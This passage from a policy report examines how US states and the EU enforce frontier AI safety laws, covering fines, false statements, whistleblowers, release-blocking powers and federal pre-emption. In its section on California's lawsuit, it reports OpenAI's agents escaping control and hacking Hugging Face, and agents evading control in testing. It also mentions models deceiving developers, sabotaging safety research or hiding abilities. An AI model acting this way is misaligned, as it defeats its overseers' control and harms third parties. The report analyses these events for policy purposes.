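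### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

None of these remedies will work without enough skilled testers. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. If five developers each submitted a new model every two months, and ten testers spent a month attacking each one, the government would need 25 testers for that work and more to test for other kinds of risk. An agency with fewer people would be tempted to let the developers run the tests and only read their reports.

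The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers in a similar way, authorising Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. The FAA has sensible reasons to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough people to check every part. Flying became much safer over the decades in which it did so.

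The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and during development Boeing gave it much more power to move the tail than originally planned. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

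Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. Those employees also answered to Boeing, which was racing to compete with Airbus. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. More FAA staff might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing also withheld information. But an agency that does little checking itself has fewer chances to notice what a company has left out.

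AI regulators could easily face the same problem. As in the imagined calendar, the virology company might test one version of its model and then add tools that raise the model's score from 61% to 74%. Officials who relied on the original report would then be using an outdated description of the model, much as the FAA engineers used an outdated description of MCAS.

In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf. An AI agency could likewise let developers run routine benchmarks, as long as it repeated a random sample itself and required them to report any important change made after testing began. It should have enough staff to run the tests for the most dangerous abilities itself from the start.

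## What happens when evidence is missing, false or unfavourable

Officials need legal power to act against a developer that publishes nothing or publishes something untrue. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on fines. If a developer honestly reports a bad result, all three states generally still let it release the model.

### Fines

California can fine a large frontier developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

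The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), which sets out the RAISE Act's penalties, covers the same four failures but raises the limit to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has the same limits as New York now does.

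The EU can impose much larger fines. As adopted in 2024, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows each limit for the virology company, which had revenue of $2 billion in the previous year.

| Jurisdiction | Who enforces | Maximum fine | Maximum for the virology company's first violation |
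|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million |
| Illinois (phased in over 2027 and 2028) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million |
| European Union | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $60 million |

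A $1 million fine is 0.05% of the virology company's annual revenue, or less than five hours' worth. Even a company just above the $500 million threshold would earn that amount in under 18 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered California's penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although the law also requires smaller ones to publish basic transparency reports, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause in New York's law has the same limit.

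### False statements

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good faith is no defence if the statement was unreasonable. If the virology company praised its safeguards without asking its own red team, it might sincerely believe what it wrote but would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

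New York's penalty clause also covers prohibited statements. The EU goes further in one respect by letting the Commission fine developers who give incomplete information in response to a formal request. A company that gives the Commission only half of the requested test results has broken the law, while a California company that publishes a very short summary may have said nothing false.

### The chance of getting caught

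The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Anyone can see when a company releases a model without a transparency report, so suppose the chance of a fine is 95%. Somebody might have to read the internal logs to discover a false test score, so suppose the chance is 5%. At the $1 million maximum, the expected fine is $950,000 for publishing no report and $50,000 for publishing the false score.

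A company that cared only about fines would rather lie than not provide a report. A court could set a lower fine for a missing report, because the amount depends on severity. But it could fine the company more than $1 million for lying only if it found several violations.

The limit is also too low to make some promises worth keeping. The virology company in the earlier example was $25 million better off without a filter. If it had promised the filter and the state had an even chance of proving that it broke the promise, the expected fine would be at most $500,000 per violation. The state would need to find 50 violations to make the promise worth keeping, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day or each model counts separately. With a possible $60 million fine in the EU, the company would build the filter if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 42%.

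These sums leave out the customers a company might lose when the public learns that it lied, and how victims could use the lie in court. But they show why better detection can't fully compensate for a low limit on penalties. The annual audits in Illinois should make violations much easier to find, because auditors will see unredacted documents. Yet even if the state caught every violation, a first one would cost the company at most $1 million.

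### Protection for employees who report problems

An employee is often the person best placed to reveal a false score. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. It applies even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

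An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed, for example, and shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter.

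The main gap is the definition of "covered employee", which includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had hidden the two successful attacks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Late amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the virology company's ten testers were contractors, SB 53 would not protect them, even though they knew the most about the attacks.

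Illinois protects a similarly narrow group. The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors.

### How much the frameworks promise

A fine for breaking a safety framework is only as useful as the framework's promises. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores and quoted the framework where they could.

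Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so frameworks could already have been much better. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

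Stelling and colleagues rated documents, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. They credited commitments without judging their quality, and another team might have scored some vague passages differently. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company rewrote its framework in February 2026.

The low scores matter more for enforcement than for predicting accidents. If a company promises to "consider" a pause, an attorney general would have to prove that the company never considered one. A promise not to release a model that scores above 60% on a named test is much easier to enforce.

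### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent public allegation under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

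OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

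The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. But the dispute shows that outsiders can use public documents to spot a possible violation within days, and that a developer can defend itself by interpreting its own promise after the release. A regulator could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to settle unclear wording before they test a model against it.

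### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The next dispute began with the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so a developer may not have to report an alarming attack. Of the four categories, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk and two require a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

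Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company over incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

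The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Those allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. The attorney general can use these older laws against conduct that SB 53 doesn't cover. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants a court order to stop the risky activities, which could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

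California's complaint against OpenAI describes two kinds of missing evidence. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack began, so at first it had nothing to disclose. Later, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

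If the state's account is right, even a subpoena can produce little when officials don't know which incidents to ask about and the company does. An inspector who can search the logs would have an advantage over a prosecutor who has to request documents.

### When the evidence is bad and the company releases anyway

The virology company could accurately publish its 61% score and the two successful attacks, release the model the same day without fixing anything, and probably still comply with SB 53, unless its framework promised not to release a model in that condition. New York and Illinois base their laws on the same disclosure duties, and the federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

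The EU's AI Act is stronger here because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Several American proposals would also create powers to stop a release or suspend a model.

| Proposal | What could stop the model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | A judgement that the model is unsafe | The federal government, with a right to challenge it in court |
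| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on evidence from the government |
| OpenAI's proposal | Failure to pass a required alignment evaluation | Whoever Congress puts in charge of the gate |
| California's AB 1 | An emergency order | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the Senate negotiations, based on two aides and two other people. The draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This would go further than requiring a company to follow its own framework, because a company that did so could still breach the duty. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

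The Senate draft would let officials act on the virology results immediately, and the company could then go to court. The advantage is speed, since a model on the market for a month may already have helped an attacker. However, officials could delay a useful model for months on weak evidence or for political reasons, even if the company eventually won.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, reverses the order by making the government persuade a court first. The word "imminent" would make this difficult. Two successful attacks by skilled testers show that the safeguards can fail, but not that anybody is about to use the model to build a weapon. By the time the government had evidence of a specific plot, blocking the release might be too late. The higher standard would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it seems badly suited to risks that appear in tests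 long before anybody exploits them.

OpenAI asked Congress in September to require developers to pass an alignment evaluation before deploying a model, which would reverse the current default. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's other requests, including common testing protocols, independent assessment and prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls. But an alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The virology model could pass because it has no harmful aims of its own, and still help a person who tricked it. That model would also need to pass a test of its safeguards, with a pass mark that the company didn't choose.

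Newsweek reports that emergency orders under California's bill AB 1 could suspend a model's training and use as well as its release, so the state could act on a dangerous model that the company had never sold. The accompanying bill, SB 27, would let the same office delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Neither power would help once a developer had published a model's weights.

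### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would for three years override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Depending on how courts read "development", California could lose its requirements for frameworks and risk summaries, its rule against false statements, and its fines. The duty to publish a transparency report might survive because it applies only on deployment. If the three years began in mid-2027 and covered audits, Illinois could not enforce its audit duty until mid-2030, two and a half years late. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might be safer, since the laws listed on its title page apply to every kind of business.

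Developers have a reasonable case for a single national standard, particularly if the states start to require different tests. OpenAI describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states build a common set of rules that Congress later adopts. This would work if Congress adopted rules at least as strong as the states' before overriding them. A law that overrode the state rules first would leave a gap that Congress might not fill quickly. Barmann noted in mid-November that a comprehensive bill still hadn't passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

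Opposition to pre-emption also comes from both parties. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 36 state attorneys general signed a letter against an earlier proposal in a defence bill.

State laws already contain a milder solution. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. Illinois has a broader clause that could cover duties other than incident reporting. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork, and the states would keep their power to enforce.

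### Reasons to test less and promise less

A company that has to disclose bad results, or might lose a release because of them, has a reason not to look for them. Suppose another month of red-teaming would cost the virology company $500,000 and have a 30% chance of revealing a serious weakness, which would delay the launch at a cost of $20 million. The expected cost of the test is $0.5 million + 0.3 × $20 million, or $6.5 million. If fixing the weakness would reduce the company's expected payments to victims by $5 million, as the filter did in the earlier example, the expected benefit is 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million, so on these figures alone the company would save money by not running the test.

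Giving officials the power to block releases would make this problem worse. If they responded to the same weakness by stopping a release worth $100 million, the expected cost of the test would rise to $30.5 million. A law that grants this power therefore needs to specify some minimum tests or have the government run them. It could also treat a missing test for a serious danger as a failed one. The company would then lose nothing by testing, and might show that the model was safe enough to release. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

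Real companies have other reasons to test. Their engineers want to know what they have built, and their corporate customers may ask for evidence. A regulator could strengthen these motives by reducing the fine for a company that finds and promptly reports its own violation. SB 53 leaves some room for this because it sets only a maximum fine.

The incentive to promise less is harder to remove. SB 53 fines a developer for breaking its framework but lets it change the framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires developers, at a minimum, to choose a voluntary safety plan and communicate honestly about it. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, other companies might conclude that OpenAI's mistake was writing a condition specific enough for outsiders to check.

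Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification before SB 53 took effect, so its fines can't be the main cause. The law may slow the trend by making companies explain material changes, but it still protects the company with the vaguest framework most from fines. New York's demand for more detail could help if officials enforce it. A stronger rule would require every framework to name its tests, the results that would stop a release, and the person with authority to stop it.
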